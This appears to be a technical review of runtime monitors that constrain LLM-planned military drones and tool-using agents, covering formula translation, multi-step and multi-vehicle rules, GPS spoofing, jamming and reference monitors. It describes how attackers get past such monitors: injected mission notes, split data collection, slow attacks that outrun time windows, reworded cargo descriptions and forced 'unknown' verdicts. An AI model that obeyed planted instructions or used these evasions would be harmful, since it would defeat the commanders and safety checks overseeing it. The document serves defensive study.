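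Fixed templates reduce the number of things that can go wrong. Experts check a pattern once, such as "no [vehicle] may be inside [area] unless [role] has authorised it within the last [number] minutes", and the model only fills the gaps. Filling in this template requires somebody to decide whose authorisation counts and how long it lasts. A template cannot prevent the model from naming the wrong village, and an order that fits no template needs a new one or gets written in one that doesn't suit it. Newcomb and Ochoa add that people need training to write requirements in a restricted form.

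Ma and colleagues tried a more flexible version. Their model breaks a requirement into a tree of conditions, time words and facts, and a conventional program then assembles the formula. This raised GPT-4o's score on the spacecraft requirements from 43.8 to 88.4 per cent. Nearly all the remaining errors came from ambiguity in the requirements. One required the system to start a heading adjustment "as soon as possible". The model translated this as "eventually", which permits any delay, but the engineers meant "at the next moment".

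Translating the formula back into plain words lets a commander check it without learning logic. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain its formula and found the explanations especially helpful in difficult cases. But a model that has made a mistake may explain the intended formula instead of the one it wrote. A separate program that translates formulas using fixed wording avoids this problem, although its wording can still be ambiguous. For example, "The drone stays out of the village until authorised" describes formula A equally well with or without the formula's second half. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend also using software that draws a formula as a timeline.

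In testing on examples, the commander judges flights instead of formulas. The flight in the first table would be a good example, since a commander who says that the 13:20 entry should be forbidden has ruled out A. Testing on examples is the only one of the four checks that can also expose a fault in the order itself, because the commander compares the flight with what he wants rather than with the sentence he gave. But it covers only the flights that somebody thought to show him.

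Software can find some of the missing examples. If a model translates the same order several times, a program can compare the formulas and produce a flight that some of them allow and others forbid. All the formulas must use the same propositions, so engineers should define those first. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), the proposition names come from each request, so no program can decide whether two formulas mean the same, and another language model judges the translations that do not match the reference exactly. Comparison also misses a mistake that every attempt contains. On the manual-override requirement, four of Newcomb and Ochoa's six models produced no correct formula in five attempts.

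These checks work better in combination, but they still miss some errors. Engineers can limit the harm by allowing model-written formulas only to add restrictions. The monitor would then accept a planner's action only if it satisfied both the model's formula and the standing rules that people had written and checked. If the formula was too loose, the standing rules would still apply, though the restriction in the new order might go unenforced. A formula that was too strict could stop the mission. The added restrictions should not apply to the fallback, because a mistranslation might forbid the only safe landing site. Authorisations relax a rule, so a person should write them in a fixed form that the monitor can check without a language model.

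## Violations spread over several steps or vehicles

A single movement can break the rule "keep out of the village", so a monitor can enforce it by checking one action at a time. Other rules forbid a combination of actions, each of which is allowed by itself. To enforce such a rule, the monitor needs a record of earlier actions. If several vehicles share the work, it also needs their records or a method that works without them.

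### Ammunition on a medical aircraft

In their medical-evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues describe a language model that helps a medical operations cell. It reads evacuation requests and calls software tools that assign aircraft, plan routes and share casualty records. Under the cell's standing policy, an aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. The planner makes four calls:

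| Call | Why it looks acceptable by itself | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Request the medical marking | The flight is an evacuation | The aircraft now has protected status |
| Plan a route across the front line | A protected flight may cross | The aircraft will leave friendly airspace |
| Amend the cargo manifest | Aircraft may carry military supplies | Ammunition is now on board |
| Cross the front line | Crossing is lawful | A marked aircraft carries ammunition into contested airspace |

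An aircraft that carries ammunition loses the protection that the marking signifies, so displaying the marking is misuse. This is hard to detect from the manifest because the cargo field still contains only the word "cargo", and the ammunition appears in a free-text description beside it. A monitor that checks only the structured fields will find nothing wrong with any of the four calls.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore use three checks. The spatial check uses a map of both places and computers to calculate where an aircraft could go and where a record could travel. It accounts for terrain as well as distance. In one example, landing zones must be at least 4 kilometres from a threat. The check rejects a zone 3 kilometres away in the open but accepts one 2.5 kilometres away because terrain shields it.

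The temporal check looks for required earlier events, such as permission to release a casualty's record. The permission must be recent enough and name the right casualty. The text check searches free-text fields for words that suggest military cargo or a casualty's identity.

Judging the ammunition case requires all three kinds of fact: the aircraft's position, the earlier grant of the marking and the description of the cargo. Being beyond the front line is not itself a violation, and a spatial check that treated it as one would block every lawful evacuation across the line. The position is therefore only a precondition for the cargo rule, which applies once the aircraft crosses the line. Kekatos and colleagues call such a precondition a guard. Adding a guard to a rule can remove refusals but cannot create new ones.

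Before a call takes effect, the monitor applies it to a copy of its records and runs the checks on the result. If a check fails, the monitor discards the copy and rejects the call. This lets it stop a sequence at the step that would complete the violation. In the ammunition case, it rejects the crossing while the aircraft is still on the friendly side.

### How much each check contributes

Kekatos and colleagues ran nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences of calls through different combinations of checks.

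| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| Spatial and temporal | 56% | 0% |
| Temporal and text | 44% | 0% |
| Spatial and text | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three, strict policy | 0% | 0% |
| Each call judged separately | 67% | 33% |

When the monitor only presumes a violation from the wording of a text, the default policy refers the call to an operator and the strict policy refuses it. The 11 per cent is one attack out of nine, and an alert operator might have stopped it.

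The percentages are rough because there were so few attacks. The researchers also generated 400 random variations. On these, all three checks together missed no attacks and refused nothing legitimate, while the best pair of checks missed 27.7 per cent of attacks.

The text check looks for forbidden content and also labels the records that contain casualty details. The other checks need these labels to identify which records to protect. The table combines the effects of both functions. When the researchers supplied correct labels from a trusted source, the share of attacks that got past the spatial and temporal checks fell from 56 to 33 per cent. A military that labelled its records properly when it created them could get the benefit of labelling without analysing any text. Labels would not help with the ammunition manifest, or with a supposedly anonymous summary, written by the planner during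 the mission, that still identifies the patient.

The last row of the table shows a simpler safeguard with no memory. It blocks any attempt to release, move or delete a record that contains casualty details, even with permission. As a result, it blocked a third of the legitimate sequences and still missed two thirds of the attacks. Kekatos and colleagues built this baseline themselves, modelling it on an existing product for restricting software agents. They did not test another monitor that keeps a history, so the comparison supports giving a monitor memory and several kinds of evidence but does not show that their design is the best way to do so.

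They also designed the attacks against their own rules, and they acknowledge that "a suite designed against a specification will flatter it". The text check is the weakest part because it uses a fixed list of words, so an attacker who describes the ammunition in other words will get it past the check.

### Attacks that other people designed

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. It applies history-based rules to recorded attacks from two public collections that other researchers built to test software agents that handle email, payments and files. STAC contains 483 chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one. AgentDojo contains runs in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from its task.

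Each of the five rules requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion. They flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC chains and 70.1 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of the legitimate runs, which Kekatos and colleagues consider too many for automatic blocking.

Part of the reason is that the recordings contain almost no approvals, since the user in AgentDojo gives one instruction at the start and sends no further messages. A rule that requires an approval therefore flags every payment, and a simple list of risky commands would work just as well.

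One rule used history that the recordings did contain, flagging a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every unapproved transfer, this cut false alarms on legitimate banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70 per cent. A drone's monitor would also be unable to tell which actions had been approved if commanders gave approvals by voice and nobody recorded them.

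### Four vehicles and one forbidden package

When several vehicles share a task, even a complete history of one vehicle may contain nothing suspicious. In the surveillance study by Kekatos and colleagues, three drones and a ground vehicle have orders to watch two sectors, but not to build or transmit a complete intelligence profile of Facility X without command approval. An enemy plants a note in the mission data instructing the vehicles to divide the work on Facility X among themselves. One drone then records the facility's coordinates, another photographs it, the third identifies its communications equipment, and the ground vehicle maps the access routes.

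Each vehicle uses a permitted sensor and stays within its own limits. A conventional task-assignment program would have ignored the note because it accepts only commands in a fixed format.

Kekatos and colleagues place monitors at three levels:

| Level | Records it uses | Examples of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Its own | Stay out of restricted areas; use only authorised sensors; keep to the vehicle's transmission limit |
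| Squad | Those of a few nearby vehicles | No more than a set number of vehicles in one zone; no task assigned twice |
| Mission | Those of all vehicles | No complete package; keep to the group's transmission limit; no entry to a sensitive zone without earlier authorisation |

The package rule belongs at the mission level. In words, a violation occurs when the vehicles have, between them, collected all four parts on a protected facility within a certain period, and command has not authorised it during that period. In symbols, there is a violation at time t if

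```
(∀x ∈ X ∃a: collect(a, x, F, [t−W, t])) ∧ ¬authorised(F, [t−W, t])
```

Here F is the facility, W is the length of the period, and X is the set of four parts: coordinates, imagery, communications and access routes. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The first half therefore requires that, for every part x, some vehicle a collected it between t−W and t. It makes no difference whether four vehicles collected one part each or one vehicle collected all four, and ten photographs still count as only one part, imagery.

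Some of the information can be combined at the squad level. In one test, one squad had collected the coordinates, imagery and communications data, and another had the access routes. Neither had a complete package, but the mission monitor combined their reports and detected the violation.

The attack on Facility X also involved excessive radio transmissions and an unauthorised entry into a sensitive zone. The vehicle monitors detected none of the three violations, but the mission monitor detected all of them when it received every report. It raised no false alarms in seven legitimate missions that resembled attacks, including one with command approval and one in which the vehicles stopped after three parts.

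Like the medical study, this one is a simulation with attacks designed against the researchers' own rules, and four people worked on both. The simulation makes the package rule easier to apply than it would be in the field, because every collection is labelled with the part it supplies. A real photograph of a facility might also show its aerials and entrance road, which would supply three of the four parts at once.

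### A limit that no single vehicle breaks

Radio transmissions can reveal where vehicles are, so commanders may limit how much a group sends. Kekatos and colleagues limit each vehicle to 500 bytes and the group to 900 bytes. An attacker wants the group to send 1,200 bytes and divides them equally among the vehicles.

| Vehicles | Bytes from each | 500-byte vehicle limit | 900-byte group limit |
|---|---|---|---|
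| 2 | 600 | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| 3 | 400 | Kept | Exceeded |
| 4 | 300 | Kept | Exceeded |
| 6 | 200 | Kept | Exceeded |

With two vehicles, each vehicle's own monitor detects the excess, but with three or more, only a monitor that adds up the transmissions can detect it. The group limit alone is enough to catch all four attacks, since 1,200 is more than 900 however the attacker divides it, although Kekatos and colleagues describe the attacker as squeezed between the two limits. The vehicle limit is useful because a vehicle can check it without contact with the others.

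Limiting each vehicle may not keep the group within its limit. Two vehicles that each send 500 bytes stay within their own limits but send 1,000 bytes together. A limit of 500 bytes per vehicle guarantees the group limit only if there is one vehicle.

### Patience, gaps in the rules and late alarms

An attacker can evade a rule that has a time window by working slowly. If the vehicles collect one part of the package every S minutes, collecting all four parts takes 3S minutes, and the monitor detects the package only if its window W is at least 3S. For example, if they collect one part every 20 minutes, the last part arrives at minute 60. A 45-minute window then reaches back only to minute 15, so the monitor no longer counts the coordinates collected at minute 0.

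Kekatos and colleagues make the window as long as the mission, which requires the monitor to store more data. An attacker can still spread the collection over several missions. A window makes sense for transmissions, because a group that sends its data slowly enough to stay under the limit is doing what the commander wanted. It works less well for the package rule, because coordinates collected last week are just as useful to somebody assembling a profile today. A rule against assembling information therefore needs records that outlast the mission, and someone must decide when old information stops mattering.

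The monitor also misses any objective that nobody wrote down, which Kekatos and colleagues list as a remaining risk. If the attacker replaces the access routes with the guards' shift times, the result may be just as valuable, but the rule is still satisfied because one of its four parts is missing. The rule could cover shift times too, but only if its designers thought of them. The second condition of the guarantee, that the rule captures the harm, is harder to meet for combinations of actions because they far outnumber single actions.

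Even with the right rule, the package monitor raises its alarm late, when the fourth part completes the package and the vehicles already have the information. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that raises an alarm when at least three vehicles collect information on the facility within 30 seconds, and it did so at the third vehicle. But an earlier alarm flags more innocent activity. A rule of this kind could flag one of the seven legitimate missions, in which collection stopped after three parts.

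In the recorded attacks on software agents, the rules gave a warning before the final harmful call in 52.4 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks, usually only one call ahead. They did so in only 11.8 per cent of STAC chains, where the harm is concentrated in the last call. A warning at the last call is still early enough if the monitor can block that call, as the medical-evacuation monitor does.

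Blocking is harder with several vehicles because each vehicle's monitor can take account only of reports that have reached it. Before the ground vehicle maps the access routes, its monitor would need a report that the drones have already collected the other three parts. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a similar problem in software development, where one agent may add new code to a product only if another agent's tests have passed. The tests pass, a later test fails, and the first agent adds the code before the report of the failure reaches it. The complete log shows the failure before the decision, but the first agent did not have that information when it decided.

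### Dividing the budget in advance

Monitors can enforce some group rules without reports from other vehicles. If a group of four vehicles may send 900 bytes in total, the commander can give each vehicle a limit of 225 bytes before the mission. Each vehicle's monitor counts the bytes its own radio sends and blocks any message that would exceed the limit. The group then cannot exceed 900 bytes, provided every transmission passes through a monitor. In the four-vehicle attack, each vehicle would try to send 300 bytes, and its monitor would stop it at 225.

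Dividing the limit among the vehicles also prevents late alarms, because each monitor acts before the transmission. The guarantee does not depend on any message, so jamming cannot weaken it. If the limit applies to a sliding window, each vehicle applies its share to every window of that length, and the vehicles do not have to agree on the time.

Database engineers have long used the same method. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, consider a number that starts at 40, must not fall below 10, and has copies in three data centres. Each centre receives 10 of the 30 available permissions to subtract one, and can use them without asking the others. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies the idea to a health budget divided among pharmacies and hospitals.

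The main drawback is that a vehicle may need more than its share. Suppose one drone has an urgent 400-byte report and the other three vehicles need 100 bytes each. The total of 700 bytes is within the group's limit, but the drone's monitor blocks the report because it exceeds the drone's 225-byte share. The problem grows with the number of vehicles. With six, each share is 150 bytes, so no vehicle can send a 180-byte message, although the group limit would allow five of them.

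Vehicles can reduce this waste by transferring unused shares. In the method that Balegas and colleagues describe, the giver subtracts the amount from its own share before the receiver can use it, so the two can never both use it. If the message is delayed, neither can use the amount until the message arrives. But a transfer needs a working link, and when the budget is for radio transmissions, the message that arranges the transfer uses some of that budget.

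Taking a share back from a silent vehicle is more dangerous. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two software agents that may each make one payment. The second agent pays. The first also sends its payment, but the reply is lost, so the controlling software assumes the first agent has failed and gives its allowance to the second, which pays again. The first agent's payment then goes through, making three payments on an allowance of two.

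The same could happen with drones. If a commander reassigns the 225 bytes of a drone that has gone silent, but that drone is still transmitting, the group could send up to 1,125 bytes. To keep the guarantee, the commander has to treat the silent drone's share as spent until there is proof that the drone did not use it. If the enemy shoots down a drone that has sent nothing, the other three may have to finish the mission with 675 bytes between them.

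Zhu and Wang prove that no method avoids this choice. Suppose two drones have lost contact and 100 bytes of the group's budget are assigned to neither of them. Neither drone can tell whether the other has already used those bytes. If both are allowed to use them, the group may exceed its limit. A drone can safely use the bytes while it is cut off only if they were assigned to it beforehand.

The method also works for other rules that limit a total or a count. For a rule that allows at most two vehicles in a zone, the commander can issue two entry permits. Engineers also use a version of it to prevent collisions, dividing the duty to get out of the way between robots. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) bases each robot's share on how strongly it can accelerate, and if both robots do their part, they stay apart. According to *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance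 under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), shares fixed in advance need no communication, but they can make robots move more cautiously than necessary. In extreme cases, a robot finds no movement that fulfils its part, so it slows to a stop, and the robots may block each other permanently.

The package rule has no total to divide among the vehicles, but a commander can withhold permission for one of the parts. If no vehicle may map access routes to Facility X without approval, each vehicle's monitor can enforce that restriction on its own, and the vehicles can never complete the package as the rule defines it. The drawback is that a ground vehicle with a harmless reason to map a road past the facility must also get approval, which it cannot request while the enemy is jamming its link.

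## False positions, missing reports and the verdict "unknown"

A monitor can count exactly how many bytes its own vehicle's radio sends. But most rules depend on facts that the monitor can only estimate, such as the vehicle's position, or that it receives in reports from other vehicles. The guarantee's third condition allows for errors in these facts only if they have a known limit.

At 15 metres a second, the braking drone needs 28.5 metres to stop, so its monitor can allow for a position error of up to 3 metres by intervening at a measured distance of 31.5 metres. If the true speed may also be 1 metre a second above the measured one, the drone may need 32 metres to stop, which adds another 3.5 metres to the margin.

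Suppose a false satellite signal puts the drone 60 metres from the boundary when it is really 20 metres away. Even if the drone braked at once, it would cross the boundary by 8.5 metres. But the monitor does not brake, because it intervenes only at 31.5 metres. If the error stays at 40 metres, the monitor intervenes when the drone is 8.5 metres inside the forbidden area, and the drone stops 37 metres inside. The monitor raises no alarm, because its data show the drone stopped 3 metres short of the boundary.

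Jamming is easier to handle than a false signal because the receiver loses the satellites and can report the loss. The monitor can then estimate the position from the last good reading and the drone's measured motion, and widen the margin as the estimate gets worse. If the error grows by half a metre a second, for example, the monitor has to intervene at 61.5 metres after a minute without satellites. The guarantee still holds, but the drone can use less and less of the map.

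### Barriers that allow for measurement error

A control barrier function can include a similar allowance. The usual condition limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink, but the monitor has to calculate h from an estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, subtract a correction that covers the worst possible error:

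```
calculated rate of change of h − ε(p + q|u|) ≥ −α(h)
```

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate, |u| is the size of the command, and p and q measure how strongly that error can distort the calculation. If the drone's measured speed is exact and its distance may be wrong by 3 metres, q is zero and the correction is 3 metres a second. At a measured 37.5 metres from the boundary, the uncorrected monitor forbids acceleration, while the corrected one requires braking at 1 metre per second squared. The q term matters when the speed is also uncertain, because the effect of braking on the margin depends on the speed.

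Dean and colleagues prove that the true system stays safe if its commands satisfy the corrected condition and vary smoothly enough. They tested the method on a simulated Segway, and Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested it on a real one that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for limited motor strength by using only the state estimate to check that a backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method designed to keep the original boundary when errors are small and guarantee a wider one when they are larger, so that a bad estimate would let the system cross the original boundary by a limited amount instead of ending the guarantee.

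These methods assume nothing about the cause of an error, so they also work against an attacker who cannot push the error beyond ε. However, an ε taken from tests without an attacker may not hold when one is present, and the same is true of other limits based on records.

### An attack that stays below the alarm threshold

Many vehicles compare each measurement with the value their software predicted and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. An attacker can avoid the alarm by adding the error gradually. Suppose a drone predicts its position from its speed five times a second, then moves its estimate a tenth of the way from the prediction towards the satellite position. It raises an alarm if the prediction and the satellite position differ by more than 2 metres. An attacker who keeps the false satellite position 2 metres ahead of each prediction shifts the estimate by 0.2 metres each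 time, or 1 metre a second. After 40 seconds the estimate is wrong by 40 metres without having triggered an alarm.

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this kind of attack, an attacker who controls every sensor and wants to remain undetected can make the estimation error grow without limit unless the system settles by itself. A drone's horizontal position does not, because only the controller brings a displaced drone back to its route, and the controller uses the false estimate.

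For systems that settle down, engineers compare the largest error in normal use with the largest error that an undetected attacker could cause. If the second is no larger than the first, the ordinary margin covers the attack too. But if they set the alarm threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms, the calculated largest error under attack is at least as large as the normal one, and usually larger. Engineers can widen the margin, which makes the vehicle more cautious, or lower the alarm threshold and accept some false alarms. They can also make the estimate follow the measurements less closely. In the example, moving the estimate a twentieth of the way toward each measurement instead of a tenth would halve the speed of the attack, but the software would take longer to correct ordinary errors.

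The analysis does not cover an attacker who is willing to set off the alarm. In that case the drone at least has a warning, although it may no longer have a reliable position.

### Comparing independent sensors

A camera that matches the ground to a map could expose the 40-metre error, because a false satellite signal does not change the pictures. How much such a comparison can prove depends on how many sensors the attacker controls. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, assume an attacker who knows the whole system, including its defences, and can make a limited number of sensors report anything at all. If every sensor measures position directly and the attacker controls one of them, there are three cases:

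- With one sensor, the monitor cannot detect the attack.
- With two, it can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is false, so two positions remain possible.
- With three, the two honest sensors agree, and their position is the true one.

If an attacker may control s sensors, the monitor can always identify the true state only if the remaining sensors still determine it after any 2s sensors are removed. Otherwise, two explanations may fit the readings equally well, each with a different set of s sensors under the attacker's control.

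The monitor can still protect the drone without identifying the false sensor, by allowing only commands that are safe for every position the drone could still be in. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, built such a monitor for a drone with eight readings, one of which might be false. The software leaves out each reading in turn and looks for a motion that fits the other seven within the limits of normal noise. If it finds none, it rules out the possibility that only the omitted reading was false. It then finds the commands that are safe for all the remaining possibilities and chooses the one closest to the requested command.

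The researchers flew a real drone around a circuit inside a 6-metre square. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square when they fixed one of the duplicate position readings at a constant value, scaled it to a quarter of its value or shifted it by 1.5 metres. With the new monitor, it returned to the square and stayed there. But the duplicate readings were copies of one estimate, and the researchers altered one copy in software, so the test does not show how the method performs with two real sensors, which always differ slightly, or with a false radio signal.

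Sometimes no command is safe for every possible position. Tan and colleagues had the drone stop when this happened, which was safe in an empty square.

The limit on the number of attacked sensors is the assumption most likely to fail in the field. Two satellite receivers count as one sensor for this purpose, since one false signal reaches both. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites attacks on the software that merges sensor data, and infers that numerical consistency alone may not be enough. Cryptographic authentication would make satellite signals much harder to forge and needs little extra computing, but it does not protect against jamming and, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), it requires infrastructure upgrades.

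### Moving a whole swarm at once

Drones in a group can use radio to measure the distances between them and check these against their satellite positions. This exposes a false signal that affects one drone. But if a false signal moves every reported position 10 metres east, the distances between the reported positions stay the same. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, show that no check based only on relative positions can detect such a shift. In their simulation, a published detector flagged a slow common shift only 1.7 per cent of the time, below its 5 per cent false-alarm rate. They cite an analysis showing that a single transmitter can shift up to nine receivers by exactly the same amount. An attacker needs several transmitters to do this to a larger swarm.

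One way to detect a common shift is to give at least one drone a position reference that does not depend on satellites, such as a camera with a map or a fixed radio beacon. The accuracy of the reference limits what this check can detect. If the reference may drift by 1 centimetre a second, or 12 metres over a 20-minute flight, the alarm has to tolerate a disagreement of 12 metres. Drift in the same direction as the attack hides another 12 metres. An attacker who shifts the drones steadily can therefore move them up to 24 metres without an alarm, even before allowing for noise. A drone whose route passes 20 metres from a village could end up over the houses.

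This limit applies to alarms based only on the size of the disagreement. Park and Yoo found that software that detects changes in how the disagreement grows could still catch the start of an attack that drift would otherwise hide, unless the attack began at the same time as the drift. Another check, which uses each drone's motion sensors and needs no independent position reference, detected every common shift they tried, at speeds of 2 to 20 centimetres a second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. The autopilot's built-in check never reacted.

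An alarm does not restore the true position. Park and Yoo recover it by combining the distances between drones with the references that some of them carry. In simulation, under a shift of about 10 metres, they located the drones without references to a median error of 0.39 metres. The method fails if the attacker controls most of the references, and nobody has tried it with real signals or drones. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes another clue to spoofing, the transmitter's parallax, which is the difference in its apparent position when seen from different drones.

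### A verdict in two parts

False signals give a monitor wrong evidence, and a jammed radio link can leave it with none. If the monitor treats missing reports as a sign that nothing is wrong, it can produce a false all-clear, which is a verdict of "not violated" when a violation has occurred.

To prevent this, the mission monitor in the surveillance study by Kekatos and colleagues gives a verdict of "violation", "no violation" or "unknown" and grades the evidence as sound, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. A gap in one vehicle's evidence lowers the grade for every mission-wide rule that depends on that evidence. The monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown" unless the evidence is sound. A violation can stand even if some reports are missing, because later reports cannot undo a transmission that has already taken place.

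This reasoning is weaker for rules with exceptions. Command approval makes it lawful to collect the complete package on Facility X, so if the approval message is missing, the monitor may report a violation that did not occur. Kekatos and colleagues found no false violations when they repeated a harmless mission with faults, but the faults they describe affected the vehicles' reports, not the commander's approvals.

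The monitor detects missing evidence in two ways. First, each event has a number, so if events 17, 18 and 20 arrive, event 19 is missing. The numbers also prevent the monitor from counting a repeated message twice. But a gap appears only when a later event arrives, and a jammed vehicle may send nothing more. The monitor therefore also uses a clock at the mission monitor, which ticks once a second whether or not any vehicle reports. If the clock advances and an expected report does not arrive, the monitor marks that vehicle's evidence as unavailable.

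The numbering does not reveal reports lost before they reach the squad coordinator. In the design that Kekatos and colleagues describe, software at the coordinator assigns the numbers and stores each event before forwarding it. A report that jamming destroys on the way there never receives a number, so it leaves no gap. Vehicles resend reports until the coordinator acknowledges them, which helps if the link recovers, but Kekatos and colleagues still list loss before storage as a remaining risk. If each vehicle numbered its own reports, the gap would show as soon as a later report got through.

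### Three incidents and three faults

Kekatos and colleagues tested the new monitor on the three violations in the Facility X attack: the complete package, the excessive transmissions and the unauthorised entry. They ran the mission without faults, then with one report missing, then with one drone jammed. They compared the new monitor with a separate monitor on each vehicle and with a central monitor that received reports from all vehicles but did not check whether any were missing.

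| Monitor | No fault | One report lost | One drone jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On each vehicle | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 9 |
| Central | 3 found | 2 found | 1 found | 3 |
| New design | 3 found | 2 found, 1 unknown | 1 found, 2 unknown | 0 |

The lost report concerned the photograph of Facility X, so the central monitor counted only three parts of the package and found no violation. The jammed drone had identified the communications equipment, which again left the count one part short. The drone's transmissions were also missing from the total, so the group appeared to have stayed within its limit.

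Under loss and jamming, the new design confirmed no more violations than the central monitor. Both found two of three when a report was missing and one of three when a drone was jammed. For the violations they missed, the new design returned "unknown", while the central monitor wrongly reported "no violation". The nine false all-clears for the vehicle monitors are partly a result of how Kekatos and colleagues counted them. They counted a false all-clear whenever every vehicle monitor reported compliance, even though those monitors cannot express mission-wide rules.

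When Kekatos and colleagues removed the check for gaps in the numbering, one false all-clear returned after the lost report. When they removed the clock, two returned under jamming. The improvement therefore came from these two simple checks, and a central monitor with both would probably have done as well. In 500 randomly varied missions with one relevant report missing, the new design never cleared a real violation and the central monitor always did. These all-or-nothing results follow from how the two designs work and do not predict performance in the field. Kekatos and colleagues describe the results as controlled experiments, not measurements of operational accuracy.

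An "unknown" verdict can later become a confirmed violation. In one test, the verdict changed to "violation" after the jammed vehicle came back and delivered its stored reports. By then the central monitor would already have issued its all-clear.

### How long to wait for a silent vehicle

Radio links often pause for a few seconds even without jamming, so the monitor has to wait before it treats silence as missing evidence. Kekatos and colleagues tried three waiting times in 300 simulated missions with irregular delays.

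| Timeout | False warnings of silence per mission | Time to detect jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | About 2.9 | Not reported |
| 5 seconds | About 0.5 | About 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0 | About 9 seconds |

They consider a 5-second timeout the best compromise. The best value in the field depends on how often the links pause, which is likely to change with the terrain and the opponent. An opponent can also jam in bursts shorter than the timeout, and then only the event numbers can show what was lost.

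A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 60 metres in 4 seconds. Waiting that long is acceptable for a rule about collecting information over a whole mission, but not for a rule that keeps the drone out of a village, so the village rule needs a monitor on the drone itself.

### Vehicles that under-report

Numbers and clocks do not reveal a false report that arrives on time. In another test, the four vehicles together sent 1,200 bytes, above the group limit of 900, but reported sending only 800. No message was missing, so a monitor that relied on their reports detected no violation. A separate radio receiver measured the true total, exposed the violation and identified the vehicles that had under-reported. When the researchers jammed this receiver, the verdict became "unknown".

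This test was exploratory and fell outside the study's main assumptions, under which vehicles may stop communicating but do not misreport their actions. Its method works for transmissions because another receiver can pick them up. Taking a photograph produces no such signal, so outside sensors are unlikely to detect it if a captured drone does not report it. The receiver must also report truthfully and be close enough to pick up transmissions from every vehicle.

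Ferrando suggests that language models could propose likely events where reports are missing, provided that the monitor discards any it cannot verify. Without that restriction, a model might fill a gap with a harmless event, and the monitor would then issue the false all-clear that the two-part verdict was meant to prevent. It is safer to use a model's guess as a reason to check a vehicle more closely than as a reason to clear it.

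### Acting on "unknown"

A commander who receives "unknown" can send another vehicle to check, wait for the link to recover, or change the mission. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, a commander learns that the monitor cannot currently certify Sector B and therefore holds or reassigns the vehicles. A false all-clear would have given the commander no reason to act.

The monitor can sometimes reach a verdict even when a report is missing. Suppose one vehicle falls silent when the other three have sent a total of 300 bytes. If the silent vehicle's own monitor has held it to its 500-byte limit, the group has sent at most 800 bytes, which is within the group limit of 900. The rule that Kekatos and colleagues use would still return "unknown" here, because its result depends on whether evidence is missing, not on whether that evidence could change the verdict.

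An opponent can force an "unknown" verdict by jamming a single vehicle. If that verdict stops the mission, the opponent can easily stop missions this way. If the vehicles carry on, he can use jamming to hide a violation, although the commander at least knows that something may be wrong. Neither response suits every rule. When a monitor cannot establish that a strike is permitted, withholding the weapon may mean losing a target, but releasing it may kill civilians. For an evacuation flight, refusing to launch may itself lead to a death.

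Commanders therefore have to choose the response to "unknown" for each rule before the mission, because jamming that stops a vehicle's reports may also block their orders to it. They can reduce what the opponent gains by making the response as narrow as the rule allows. For example, an "unknown" on the package rule could block further collection on Facility X while the vehicles keep watching Sectors A and B. Each vehicle's monitor has to apply that block when it loses contact with the mission monitor, since the verdict may never reach it.

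## Whether the monitor can be bypassed or misled

The fourth condition of the guarantee is that every relevant action passes through an intact monitor, because even a monitor with perfect information fails if an action never reaches it. Computer scientists have studied this condition since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer.

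### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of these users might be an enemy agent who could run any program he liked. The study recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what each user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must check every attempt. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny.
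- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works.

A drone's planner is in the position of that hostile user, since engineers have to assume that an opponent chooses everything it writes. An invented list of permissions for a drone might look like this, where "request" means that the monitor decides first:

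| Who | Flight | Camera | Map of forbidden areas | Authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Request | Request | Read | Read |
| Commander | Request | Request | Change | Issue |

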